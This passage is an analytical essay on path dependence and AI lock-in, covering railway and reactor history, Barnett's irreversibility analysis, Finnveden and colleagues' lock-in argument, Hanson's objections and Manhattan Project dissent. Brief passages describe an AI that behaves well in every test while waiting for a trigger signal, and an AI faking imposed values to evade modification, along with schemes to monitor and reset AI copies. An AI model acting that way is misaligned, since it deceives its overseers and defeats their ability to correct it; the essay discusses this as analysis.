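British railways are a stronger example of an expensive mistake. They carried coal in very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites estimates by the economic historian Peter Scott that larger wagons, owned and controlled by the railways, would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. The collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they replaced a large share of the wagons. Reform came only after the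 government nationalised the railways and the mines. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from them.

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) makes a similar argument about light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Engineers adapted the design from submarine reactors, and the US government hurried it into civilian use during the Cold War to demonstrate peaceful nuclear power. Experience with the design then made it the sensible choice for each new buyer. Cowan thought other designs might have been better with equal development, but they never got it, so the claim is hard to test. The case is still a useful warning for governments that want to build AGI before their rivals, because they might adopt whichever training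 method is ready first and then find that all their later experience favours it.

### Path dependence in politics

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Paul Pierson (2000) argued that political institutions are especially prone to path dependence. Citizens cannot choose a different tax law the way customers can often switch to a rival product. People who gain power can use it to change the rules in their own favour. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, and politicians facing an election have little reason to make sacrifices for benefits that will arrive in 20 years. The designers of institutions also often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind their successors.

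If Ardenia's ministries had built their databases and trained their staff around one version of the shared system, each would lose by switching alone, even if all would gain by switching together. The typists faced a similar problem, but ministries can also influence the rules for proposing a switch.

People who lose from an arrangement may organise too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually disempowers people who hardly resist. He expects early technical and political choices to shape later AI systems, but expects conflict to redirect some of the paths those choices set. His historical examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting direct effect.

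Constitutions are a good test of how well political rules resist change, since their drafters usually intend them to last and make them hard to amend. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2009) estimated that national constitutions written since 1789 have a life expectancy of only about 19 years. The American constitution is a rare exception. Their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, also found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend and if more groups took part in making them. If a constitution is too hard to amend, people who want one change may have to replace the whole document.

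These findings show that writing a rule down does little to make it permanent. Bad rules can still be hard to reform, because many constitutions ended in coups or wars, and a new text can leave the same army or party in charge. Constitutions also fall because someone becomes strong enough to overturn them. Some writers think advanced AI could prevent this and make institutions last for millions of years.

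### Acting before the effects are known

Arthur's model helps explain Collingridge's dilemma, that control is easy before people know a technology's effects and hard afterwards. At the start, two purchases could probably have made B the winner, but nobody had enough experience to know whether it was the better technology. By the time a hundred people had used A and could describe its faults, switching to B would have been very expensive.

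In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge advised people to prefer choices that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, adds that competent institutions take a long time to build. A government that waits for clear evidence may therefore have nobody able to act on it when it arrives.

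### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases his analysis on a treaty he helped write, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under such a treaty, states would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine these limits.

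Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make this unworkable. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible. Some of the main ones are:

| Development | Barnett's rating | What reversal would require |
|---|---|---|
| States refuse international inspections | Reversible | A change of policy |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult | Finding and collecting the chips |
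| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Substitutes, or acceptance of the loss |
| Training methods become more efficient | Almost impossible | Making people forget the methods |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Proof that no copy remains |
| Someone releases such a model | Almost impossible | Recovering every copy |

A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so governments could still track most of it. Smuggling makes this harder, and states that expect a ban may build secret stockpiles. Barnett rates the loss of tracking as difficult to reverse in his table, but he also writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The milder rating seems more plausible if governments still control new production, because old chips break down and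 become outdated. But more efficient training methods would keep old chips dangerous for longer.

Barnett cites estimates that such methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips to train, 16 chips would be enough after about eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two years at the faster rate. The proposed treaty does not cover clusters smaller than that, so inspectors would then have to start looking for them. The trend may not continue that far, especially if states restrict research, but states could not take back methods that researchers had already published.

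A dangerous model would be an even harder problem, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train may need only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models fit on a portable drive, at about a terabyte. If a developer shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might stop the copies from spreading, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another.

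Even if a model never left Corvane's data centre, training would normally leave many copies of its weights on different chips. Corvane could delete them all, but no known method would let it prove to Belmark that it had, so Belmark would have to act as if the model still existed.

### Costly to undo or impossible to undo

Spain's railways have a wider gauge than France's, and Puffert gives an estimate of 5 billion dollars for converting them. That has been too expensive so far, but Spain could pay it if the benefits grew. Published model weights, by contrast, cannot be recalled at any price. Most older examples of lock-in could, like the Spanish gauge, be reversed for enough money, so they are a poor guide to Barnett's worst cases.

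Whether a release can be reversed affects how long a developer should wait. Suppose Corvane thinks that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Publishing the weights would bring a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not, so publishing now is worth −1 on average. If a year of tests would show which it is but reduce the benefit to 8, waiting is worth 7.2. Now suppose Corvane keeps the weights and sells access instead, so that it can withdraw a dangerous model after a loss of only 5. If the benefit of a safe model is still 10, starting at once is worth 8.5, which is more than the 7.2 from waiting for the tests.

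Waiting can also do permanent harm, because patients may die before a delayed system finds a cure. And the tests may not settle the question. Barnett thinks there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. He therefore recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power remotely. He argues that these steps would cost relatively little now and would not commit anyone to a halt.

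They might have more serious drawbacks than Barnett suggests. If small buyers have to rent, the companies that own the large data centres will become more powerful, and Barnett himself lists the political influence of AI companies as a threat to restraint. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns more generally that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power, although it still favours keeping the option. Belmark, for example, might agree to move its chips into monitored data centres in Ardenia so that the two states could pause together. If they later fell out, Belmark would have no chips to build its own system.

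## Whether advanced AI could make early choices permanent

If Ardenia took in Belmark's chips and used them to build a superintelligent system, Belmark could still hope that Ardenia's government would one day fall or change course, as powerful governments usually have within a few generations. Some researchers think AI could remove that hope, because a government that never lost a war and whose officials never died or wavered could keep its early choices in force for millions of years.

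### What counts as lock-in

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe as locking humanity into a bad set of futures, with no people, no civilisation or only a terrible one. He defines lock-in as the point where key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in differently. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.

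Suppose Ardenia's president comes to rule the world and bans all religion. She could easily repeal the ban but never will, and her subjects find it almost impossible to change. Whether the ban is locked in under Ord's definition therefore depends on whose options count. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what a very well-informed observer would predict. The observer has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot foresee matters of chance, such as the weather. On their account, the ban is locked in if this observer would confidently expect it to last.

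They admit that their definition does not distinguish a society that has thought about its values for centuries, and would still listen to a good argument, from one that rashly locked in its first guess.

| Case | Almost impossible to change (Ord) | Uncertainty sharply reduced (Finnveden and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler who could change course but never will | Depends on whether her own options count | Locked in |
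| An equally powerful ruler who has not made up her mind | Depends on whether her own options count | Not yet locked in |
| A thoughtful society that is open to argument but unlikely to change its mind | Not locked in | Locked in |

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers the definition of lock-in based on uncertainty, because he regards rulers who could change society but won't as a central case. He thinks a feature can be locked in without staying the same. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, the US system of government might change many times, but the long-run future could still be different because of who won. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting path dependence, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear before something counts as locked in.

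The most worrying kind of lock-in is value lock-in, in which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than was once possible and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Finnveden and colleagues count this as lock-in even if it eventually ends, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and greatly affects how good the future is.

### Storing values without loss

Finnveden and colleagues argue that the long-run future is open now but could become settled once AGI exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their view conflicts with several proposed reasons why no early choice could matter in the long run. The outcome might already be settled, because humanity is almost certain to die out within a million years, because competition will turn all intelligent life into whatever reproduces fastest, or because reflection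 will lead everyone to the same moral goal. Another possibility is that the next thousand years will always be unpredictable, so nothing ever settles.

A written constitution preserves words, but later readers disagree about what they mean. A government with AGI could also store a whole mind that understood the constitution and would answer questions about new cases. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

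Computers can keep such a mind intact by comparing copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year. With three copies, the majority is wrong about a given bit about 3 times in a million. With 21 copies of a one-terabyte file, the chance of even one uncorrected error in a billion years is about 3 in a million. Protecting the mind while it runs also takes little extra hardware. The amount grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles it.

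These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy, which would not be true if a meteor hit a building that held all 21. The government would therefore have to keep the copies far apart and replace any it lost.

### Building AI that shares the values

The stored mind would achieve little if other officials ignored it. Governments today must rely on people, who also care about their own survival, status and families. AI workers might pursue a government's goals more single-mindedly, although developers do not yet know how to ensure this.

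Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A government that already dominated the world could ban competing systems and take as long as it liked to study its own, even if its own were slow and expensive.

An AI might not need to share its makers' values perfectly to preserve them better than human successors would. Suppose each human generation passes on 95 per cent of the founders' values that it inherited. After 20 generations, only about 36 per cent would be left. A founder might prefer to hand over once to an AI that shared 80 per cent of her values and never had to hand over again. This is a crude way to count values, and the missing 20 per cent could include the ones that matter most.

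### Keeping the values from drifting

People's values change with hunger, age, pressure from friends and new arguments. Developers could probably build AI without most of these causes of change, but any useful system has to keep learning. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as they seem to be in people, learning could alter them. For example, a system meant to protect democracy might become unsure who counts as a voter after learning a lot about digital minds.

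The government could deal with this by starting fresh copies of the original system for each hard case. It would give each copy only the information it needed, and present the facts and arguments to different copies in different orders. If the answers depended on the order, the government would have reason to suspect drift. Otherwise it could accept the majority answer. With eleven copies, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging the case, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time.

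Voting among copies of an AI system removes only random mistakes. If the same argument misled every copy, they would all vote for the mistake. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that supervisors watch for signs that the systems' goals are changing, without hearing the argument that caused the change. A government afraid of such arguments could also forbid its systems to consider certain ideas, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology altogether. An incoherent set of values might then survive because nobody was allowed to examine it.

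The government would treat the ordinary working systems similarly, often resetting them to a tested state and having less experienced copies check their work. A disloyal system might still behave well in every test and wait for a signal that testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Supervisors would then have to watch it whenever such a signal appeared, or read its intentions directly from its internal computations, which may or may not be possible.

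### Holding off disasters and enemies

The last step assumes that the government already has unchallenged military and economic power, as the first AGI project might if it became a world government. Local accidents could not destroy it, because it would keep spare copies of everything it needed. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, but AI does not need crops and could run on nuclear power. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural risks for a million years, and an AI-run civilisation should do better.

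Rebels would be weak because the government would not need their work. It could also afford to watch them. Finnveden and colleagues note that chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about 10 dollars an hour in 2022. At that price, having one AI watch each of 8 billion people day and night would cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, around six times the world's output. If computing became six times cheaper every ten years, the slow end of the historical range they cite, the yearly cost would fall below 20 trillion dollars after two decades. A government might need much less surveillance if it only had to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping into space.

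This could make a violent revolution impossible, but a government could still hold elections and let people vote to change the laws.

Finnveden and colleagues are not equally confident about every step:

| Step | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| Storing values without loss | Seems solid |
| Building AI that shares them | Somewhat less certain |
| Preventing drift | Somewhat less certain, though success is more likely than not |
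| Preventing disruption once dominant | Seems solid, apart from alien civilisations |

They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could also stop changing in every other way. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and say the arguments support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

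The argument for lock-in over such long periods looks weakest on drift. The researchers know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every cause of change. If an overlooked problem had even a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of permanently changing the government's values, the original values would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years. The government would need a way to notice and undo such changes, and resetting the system would not help if the people or machines in charge of the resets had changed too.

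### Why earlier regimes fell

History seems to be evidence against permanent lock-in. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also bring down a system without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a single world government, there would be no foreign countries to invade it or for its members to compare it with.

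The deaths of leaders have also caused change. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and the old religion returned after he died. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both claims could be true, since most dictators lose power before old age, while regimes that keep their leaders for life change most when those leaders die. Curing ageing would therefore not be enough by itself to make early choices permanent.

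New technology has also upset old regimes, but this might end if people eventually discovered almost everything there was to discover, or if a government kept them from looking. Past rulers always needed soldiers and police, who could refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler with machines that reliably followed orders would not need them.

These answers show that the old causes of instability might disappear, but new ones could replace them. Finnveden and colleagues say that their list of causes is not exhaustive, and they are unsure, for example, whether a more centralised world would be more vulnerable to a single computer attack. MacAskill compares history so far to a spinning roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly and then settles in one slot. A roulette ball settles because friction slows it down, so the comparison works only if something similar will slow history down.

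### More ways for values to last

MacAskill proposes several mechanisms that could slow change, including immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Very long lives would also give rulers a selfish reason to make their power last, because they would still be there to enjoy it.

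Rulers could also design the next generation. Most new minds will probably be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then hardly need surveillance, since the population would not want to rebel. Values could also become permanent without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better theories replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents could end it by making sure their children agreed with them.

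People might even make their own beliefs or preferences permanent. A religious believer could make his faith immune to evidence, or someone could choose to want to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to. Someone who had done this would no longer want to undo it. This would matter most if such people also held power for a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI could let a country make an irrevocable promise, for instance to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would hurt the country itself.

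These mechanisms all help people control what comes after them, but MacAskill thinks power could also last because nobody was able to take it away. Castles and trenches once made defence easier than attack, until new weapons overcame them. If star systems were permanently easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners could keep them for as long as they liked. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so space might be divided up soon after AI transformed industry.

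Early choices could become permanent even if no single state ruled the world. Two states could each settle half the galaxy under different laws, and their relative shares could last for billions of years. If they auctioned the star systems instead, whichever state was richer at the time would gain a lasting advantage. Whether these divisions lasted would depend heavily on military technology in the distant future, and nobody knows whether it will favour defence.

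### An estimate of how much this century will settle

MacAskill wrote his essay to answer the view that, apart from extinction, the effects of anything people do now will fade over time. He thinks even extinction may be less final than that view assumes. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than 50 per cent. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If both chances were exactly 50 per cent, the chance of the region staying empty would be 25 per cent.

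He also estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose the future will be either wonderful or worthless, and each now seems equally likely. The variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, a well-informed observer could put the odds at 79 to 21 either way. Much would still be uncertain, but that would be an enormous change for one century.

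The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement rather than the result of data or a formal model. It depends on his judgements that AGI will probably arrive this century, that it will more likely than not lead to explosive growth, that power may well become concentrated, and that people who can make their power last will often try to do so. When he wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 90 per cent chance that AGI, by one definition, would arrive by 2100, but there is no comparable evidence for the later steps. Someone who doubts any of those steps has reason to put the fall in variance well below a third.

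### How temporary power could become permanent

A government could make itself permanent in stages, without being perfectly stable at the start. If the leaders of a new world government were fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return would come when the leaders secured their first 10 years, long before anyone had the technology to rule for a million years.

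Whether such a government survives depends on how fast its risks fall. If it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, its chance of surviving *n* periods is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to zero. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the chance is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which never falls below about 81 per cent. A falling risk is not always enough, as the middle row shows:

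| Risk of losing power in each period | Still in power after 10 periods | After 100 | After 1,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.003 per cent | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on | 74 per cent | 59 per cent | 47 per cent | 0 |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 per cent and so on | 81 per cent | 81 per cent | 81 per cent | 81 per cent |

In the middle row, the risk in each period is 10 per cent divided by the period's number. The risk approaches zero, but the sum of the risks over all periods is infinite, so the government eventually falls. To have a chance of lasting forever, a government has to reduce its risk fast enough for the sum to be finite, which is impossible if the risk always stays above some fixed minimum, however small.

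However, a government can last a very long time without being permanent. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the one before, so 20 periods cover more than 10 million years. Even with a constant 10 per cent risk per period, the government would have a 12 per cent chance of surviving them all. Nearly all of the danger would come early in that span, which suggests that opponents should worry more about the first few decades than about far-future technology.

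He speculates that the American founders may already have started such a process by writing liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI-run institutions on those values, the founders' choices in the 1780s would have shaped the very long run. Most other constitution-writers had similar hopes, but few of their documents have lasted nearly as long.

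### Competition and decay

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, nobody is in charge, and competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common.

The difference matters because the remedies conflict. Strong rivals help prevent a takeover, but somebody would have to restrain them to keep competition from determining everyone's values. MacAskill's later essay separates the mechanisms much more clearly, which answers the complaint about confusion, but the remedies still conflict.

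In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition could lead to a future that almost no one would have chosen. His precedent is the rise of agriculture, which nobody chose and which spread under competitive pressure. A world government, strong cooperation among many states or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent such a future, and he finds it hard to see how people could prevent it without at least one of them. Much the same conditions could also let a bad set of values last.

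Hanson also denies that immortality makes values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but it "consistently rots". He sees good reason to doubt that AGI will keep its values in a separate part of its mind that learning cannot change.

Besides relying on immortality, Finnveden and colleagues describe a government that would keep bringing back the same minds, whereas a city council changes partly because new people join it. Their answer to the decay of software is less complete. Old programs often fail because the machines and programs around them have changed, so somebody has to keep updating them, and each update could introduce drift. A government could avoid this by keeping the surrounding technology unchanged, but it would have to give up most technological progress. Hanson's objection is therefore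 much stronger against a civilisation that keeps growing and exploring than against one that stagnates.

He also argues that only a very sudden takeover, in which one AI quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, could impose a single set of values on the world. He considers such a takeover unlikely. The case for lock-in does not depend on it, however, because a coalition might take control gradually, or states could sign treaties that AI enforced. But each of these routes requires the other great powers to agree or to be too weak to resist.

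Hanson notes that even a power that ruled Earth for a long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. That is fair, but a billion years of bad government would still be a catastrophe.

### What remains if nothing is locked in

Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove several sources of change: ageing, the replacement of generations, natural shocks and the disorder that no government can fully control. He thinks it could also weaken the desire for reform, if there was little left to improve.

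He thinks technology is less likely to remove military competition than any other source of change. A government with perfect control at home could still lose a war. Competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained a lead equal to centuries of ordinary progress, if the great powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if space settlements were easy to defend. He does not claim to know whether any of these conditions will be met.

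If competition continues, the long run could still be predictable, because the galaxy might fill up with the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings, who do little except fight for resources. Karnofsky distinguishes this from a future in which governments make whatever they like permanent, and from one that stays open, perhaps because people have deliberately protected diversity. He argues that if events this century determine which of the three happens, this century will be exceptionally important, even if the future stays open.

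Almost any outcome would confirm this century's importance under Karnofsky's argument, which is a weakness. If the future is truly open, people in 2500 could still choose lock-in, and their century would have as good a claim to importance as ours. The argument works better if the protections for openness are very hard to remove, but then the open future contains some lock-in too.

He thinks most of what he cares about in the series would hold even without lock-in. AI could still bring about a world in which humans no longer direct events, and this century would be the last chance to shape that transition. He would have to drop only the claim that particular choices will last for billions of years.

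### Flawed copies and honest reflection

Lock-in by a human government also requires that developers can give AI the values they intend. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can do this. According to Hanson's summary of their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), knowing how a mind was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. For example, evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but it would have been very hard to predict that they would like sucralose, which contains almost no energy.

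*Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that an AI able to respond to reasons would treat imposed values as external constraints, pretending to hold them while looking for ways around them, especially if its makers threatened to modify it. The argument is philosophical, and the paper includes no experiments on whether such systems' goals drift.

If either argument is right, resetting a system would only bring back the original flaw, and a majority of flawed copies would agree with each other. This is a strong objection to the claim that a government could lock in its own values, but a weaker one to lock-in generally. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned systems will probably end up in charge. Those systems might then preserve values that no human chose, although they too would have to solve alignment to build successors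 that shared their goals.

A happier possibility is that reflection undermines lock-in by leading governments that started with different values to agree. This would happen if moral questions have right answers, or if all careful thinkers would reach similar conclusions for some other reason. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, in this case, not every one of a wide range of values could last in a society committed to philosophical inquiry. They could still last in a society that refused to inquire.

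MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge through reflection. Even if they are wrong, the most important early choice would be whether to keep thinking. A ruler who believed that reflection leads everyone to the truth, and was sure she already had it, might see no reason to let anyone else keep thinking.

### Possible, likely or desirable

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly examines whether extreme stability is feasible, and warns that being feasible does not make it likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution that they could not later change. Those who did would have to reach agreement with other powerful people, and that could be much harder than paying for the institution.

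There are nevertheless reasons to expect some people to try to make early choices permanent. Rulers have often used force to make their beliefs last, sometimes with success. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Wealth from AI could make stability easier to afford, and AI-enforced compromises could appeal to states that cannot trust each other's promises. People might also want more stability for their own safety. If AI made political and military events move a thousand times faster, a person would live through a thousand years' worth of upheaval in one year.

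Even a small chance of lock-in adds up over a very long time. If a society has a 1 per cent chance each decade of entering a state that it will never leave, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. Karnofsky similarly argues that an open society faces the temptation to lock in its choices repeatedly, and that a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough. The calculation assumes that some states are permanent, so it is not evidence that permanence is possible.

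Whether lock-in would be good depends on what is locked in and who decides. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that AI could perpetuate the defects in today's values and end moral progress. A global dictator would be especially dangerous. MacAskill expects people who seize such power to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average, and they would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed. The methods used to maintain lock-in could also be cruel. If AI systems have morally important interests, a government that constantly reset, tested and supervised them might be committing a moral catastrophe, whatever laws it enforced.

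Many people would like basic human rights to last for millions of years, and some stability may be needed to stop a future tyrant from locking in something worse. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox". He hopes for a long period of reflection in which humanity is safe from disaster and takes no irreversible steps. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to protect such a period by limiting competition between nations could also lock in the values of its time. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

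Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be good if it allowed change only through a few processes that people endorsed, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. It would need much the same loyal AI and protection against rebels as a tyranny. The difference would show only when the public voted for something the people controlling the AI did not want.

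## How dissent works and when it fails

If the people controlling the AI ignored the public's vote, the voters would need someone inside the institution to object. Dissenters usually have less formal power than the people they oppose, so their influence depends on what they know, what they can withhold and where else they can go.

### Leaving, speaking, refusing and acting alone

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit), as customers do when they switch brands, or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty keeps them complaining for a while before they leave. Workers can also keep their jobs but refuse a particular order, or act alone, for example by publishing a document their employer wants kept secret.

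An engineer who resigns from Corvane hardly affects the shared system if a hundred others could do her job. Her departure matters more if her skill is scarce, and more still if a rival project would hire her. A complaint works only if it reaches someone in power with information they lack, such as a failed safety test. Refusal also depends on scarce skill, but it works best when many people refuse together, because Corvane can't easily dismiss them all. Acting unilaterally requires only access, so one engineer with a copy of the model weights can publish them even if the whole board objects.

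Dissent can weaken when it is easy to leave. Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with them. The most demanding customers had switched to lorries, so nobody was left to complain loudly, and public money covered the losses. An AI company may likewise hear fewer objections if its most worried researchers keep moving to a more cautious rival. But people who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman noted that American officials who doubted the Vietnam War rarely resigned over it. Their superiors learned to expect their objections, listened politely and continued the war.

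### A physicist leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, in early 1944 because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves saying over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

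Fear of Germany had also motivated many of Rotblat's colleagues, but they stayed. Most often, they told him they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists on the project had no scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

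Security officers had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it easily, and the head of intelligence conceded it was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, after a box of his papers had disappeared on the train to New York. According to the Nuclear Museum, the United States did not let him back in until 1964 because of the spying accusation.

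OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, calls Rotblat the only wartime scientist to leave Los Alamos for moral reasons. But Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British also pushed him out. French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, a known Communist, which caused a row between Washington and London. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. After the war Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme. Both accounts may be right, since Rotblat could have wanted to leave while Chadwick was glad to see him go.

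His departure did not slow the project, which had plenty of other physicists. It might have encouraged colleagues with similar doubts, but he was not allowed to tell them his reasons and did not publish them until 1985. Leaving did free him to campaign. He helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

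### The Chicago scientists object

On 1 June 1945, the committee advising the US government on the atomic bomb concluded that the country should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff the next day. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he was convinced that scientists should have a large part in the decision, and his briefing prompted a burst of activity.

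A committee led by the physicist James Franck finished its response on 11 June. The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, predicted that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years and that an arms race would follow unless states agreed on effective international control. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb to the world in an uninhabited area. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, far sooner than Groves had expected.

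Franck carried the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum, so he had to leave it behind. A few days later, the government committee's four scientific advisers, who included Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, considered a demonstration. In Atomic Archive's *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that no demonstration was likely to end the war and that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". After giving this military advice, they added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The committee confirmed its decision on 21 June.

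Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had rejected them. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed the final version on 17 July. Others signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, including Howard Gest, who later wrote the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, so it went from Compton to Groves, who held it until 1 August, a week after the order to bomb Japan. Truman was abroad and almost certainly never saw the petition.

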